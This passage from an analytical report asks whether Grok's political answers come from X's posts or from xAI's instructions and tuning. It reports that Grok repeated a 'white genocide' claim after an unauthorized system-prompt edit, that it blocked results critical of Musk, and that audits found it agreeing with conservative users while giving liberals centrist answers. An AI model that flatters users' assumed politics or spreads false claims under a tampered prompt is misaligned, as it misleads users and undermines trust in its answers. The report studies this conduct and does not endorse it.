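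A developer can deliberately make a chatbot partisan. Brookings found that Arya, the chatbot on Gab, another conservative social network, gave conservative answers to almost every question. It scored as a "faith and flag conservative", the furthest right of Pew's categories, and rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. Brookings attributes this to deliberate fine-tuning. Arya was also inconsistent. Its answers varied on 42.5 percent of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and it sometimes garbled the answer options into phrases such as "agreeStrongly". Truth Search's liberal answers therefore probably reflect how little anyone had modified the model.

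### Edits and promises at xAI

Changes to Grok's instructions provide the clearest evidence of a developer's influence. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without approval.

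An edit in May had more obvious effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a staff member added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt. Grok then repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the line. An AFP article in The Sun Malaysia reports that nobody had asked Grok for the posts and that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". This suggests that the system prompt caused the posts, not the threads, though the person who edited it may have acted against the company's wishes.

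Musk has also promised publicly to change Grok's politics. In June 2025, a user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence tends to be more deadly, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and said he would fix it. In July, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response", and the next day's version named low fertility rates instead.

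The New York Times tried to measure how far Grok as a whole had moved, because promises and single answers don't show that. It put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This kept X's threads and users out of the test. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the prompt from 6 July, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

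By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers to the 41 questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage FlowingData (2025) quotes from the newspaper. xAI's instructions clearly changed Grok's answers, but the moves to the left partly offset the moves to the right.

The newspaper also tested a business version of Grok without these instructions, and The Decoder describes its answers as much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If training on X posts had given Grok a strong political lean, this version should have shown it. The developer's instructions are therefore a more likely cause of the slant on X than the training data. The posts may still have influenced Grok, since a model that learns from users who disagree with each other might end up with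 no clear lean.

Later results suggest that xAI's influence goes beyond short-lived edits. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT adapted to every user, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, so in the terms of accommodation theory it converged only toward conservatives.

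Grok had not always done this. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the older release had accommodated liberals on abortion too. xAI had access to X's posts for both releases, so that access alone can't explain the difference. New instructions or different post-training could, which favours the developer's influence as the explanation. But xAI may also have trained the two releases on different posts, or on different signals of what X's users like.

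The developer's influence can be unintentional. In November 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* compared several Grok models through the API, using the same ethnonationalist claim as in its web tests. The two Fast models, which the paper says power the default Grok on X, gave the claim average credibility scores of 70 and 75. Grok 3 gave it 30 and Grok 4 gave it 24, both within the range of 15 to 45 for other companies' models. When the Fast models reasoned before answering, their scores fell to between 50 and 54.

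All the models handled basic evolutionary theory correctly, so the high scores did not come from general ignorance of biology. X posts are a poor explanation for such a large gap between models from the same company, unless xAI used them very differently in the Fast models. The gap more likely comes from how xAI built or tuned those models. xAI may have been trying only to make them fast and cheap, not to change what they say about ethnic groups.

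Sometimes the platform and the developer act together. In a post on X in June 2025, Musk asked users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, which he defined as things that were politically incorrect but true. It is unclear whether xAI used the replies. If it did, Grok was trained on what users wrote about a subject Musk chose, and those users were mostly people who read his posts.

Researchers running the four-version experiment would count such replies as platform text and attribute their effect on the model to the platform. To measure how much of that effect came from Musk's selection, they could train one copy of a model on the replies and another on a random sample of X posts, matched in number and length. The difference between the copies would measure the effect of asking that audience for that kind of post.

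### Similarity among rival models

Chatbots from different companies may also resemble each other because they learn from similar data by similar methods, and partly from text that other models wrote. *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* (Dolan, 2025) describes a November 2025 study by Manny Rayner, a researcher at the University of South Australia. Rayner had Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek each argue for or against ten polarising statements, or decline to take a position. All five reached the same verdict on nine. Grok agreed with the others that human emissions cause global warming and that Trump is a "chronic liar". The models differed only on how readily life arises on Earth-like planets, which scientists haven't settled.

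This is evidence against the idea that X gave Grok a different set of beliefs, but the test was lenient. The ten statements formed five opposing pairs, so they covered roughly five questions, such as whether the Earth is 6,000 or about 4.5 billion years old. Competent models should agree on most of them simply because the evidence is clear. Rayner also told every model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant", which might override a more partisan default, and did not show the models an X thread.

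*Evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports a broader test from July 2025, in which Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing models, asked Grok 4 and three rivals 2,500 political questions. Grok 4 scored left of centre, close to Claude Opus 4. This test was also run outside X, so its result fits the New York Times' finding about Grok without its public instructions.

The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff, whose argument Dolan summarises, attributes the resemblance to shared aims in post-training. Developers want their models to be honest and harmless, so the models defer to scientific consensus and avoid language that could promote discrimination. Hagendorff argues that these aims overlap with progressive moral views. Data filtering may add to the resemblance, since a developer that selects web text resembling conversations with GPT-4 makes its model a little more like OpenAI's.

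The best-known evidence that models resemble each other comes from creative writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent, alongside many rarer images. The models favoured one idea heavily, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the study tested.

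Schaeffer and colleagues also question how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The original study's baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceeded the original study's threshold for strong similarity. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real resemblance remains. But without answers from people, we can't tell how much of that resemblance is peculiar to models, since people might compare time to a river almost as often.

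If two chatbots sound alike on X, researchers would have to check whether models that have never run there sound the same before concluding that X influenced both. Schaeffer and colleagues studied 15 models, all from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so their results don't measure how closely Grok resembles its rivals.

Shared causes seem to explain the systems' behavior better on settled questions than on contested ones. Timoneda found that five of the six systems held firm with every user on climate change and Nazism, although Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. The systems differed widely from one another on abortion. All six adapted to the user when the topic was pineapple on pizza, so a system that refused to adapt on abortion was following a policy rather than lacking the ability.

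Grok may since have moved further from its rivals. In March 2026, Fox News quoted an xAI spokesperson who called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". The article describes a post, shared by Musk, in which four chatbots had to say yes or no to whether Trump is racist. Grok answered "No", while Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT wouldn't give a one-word answer. xAI has an interest in sharing examples that set Grok apart, so this is much weaker evidence than a test with questions chosen in advance. The company's wish to stand out is also a reason to suspect the developer before the platform when Grok's political answers differ from its rivals'.
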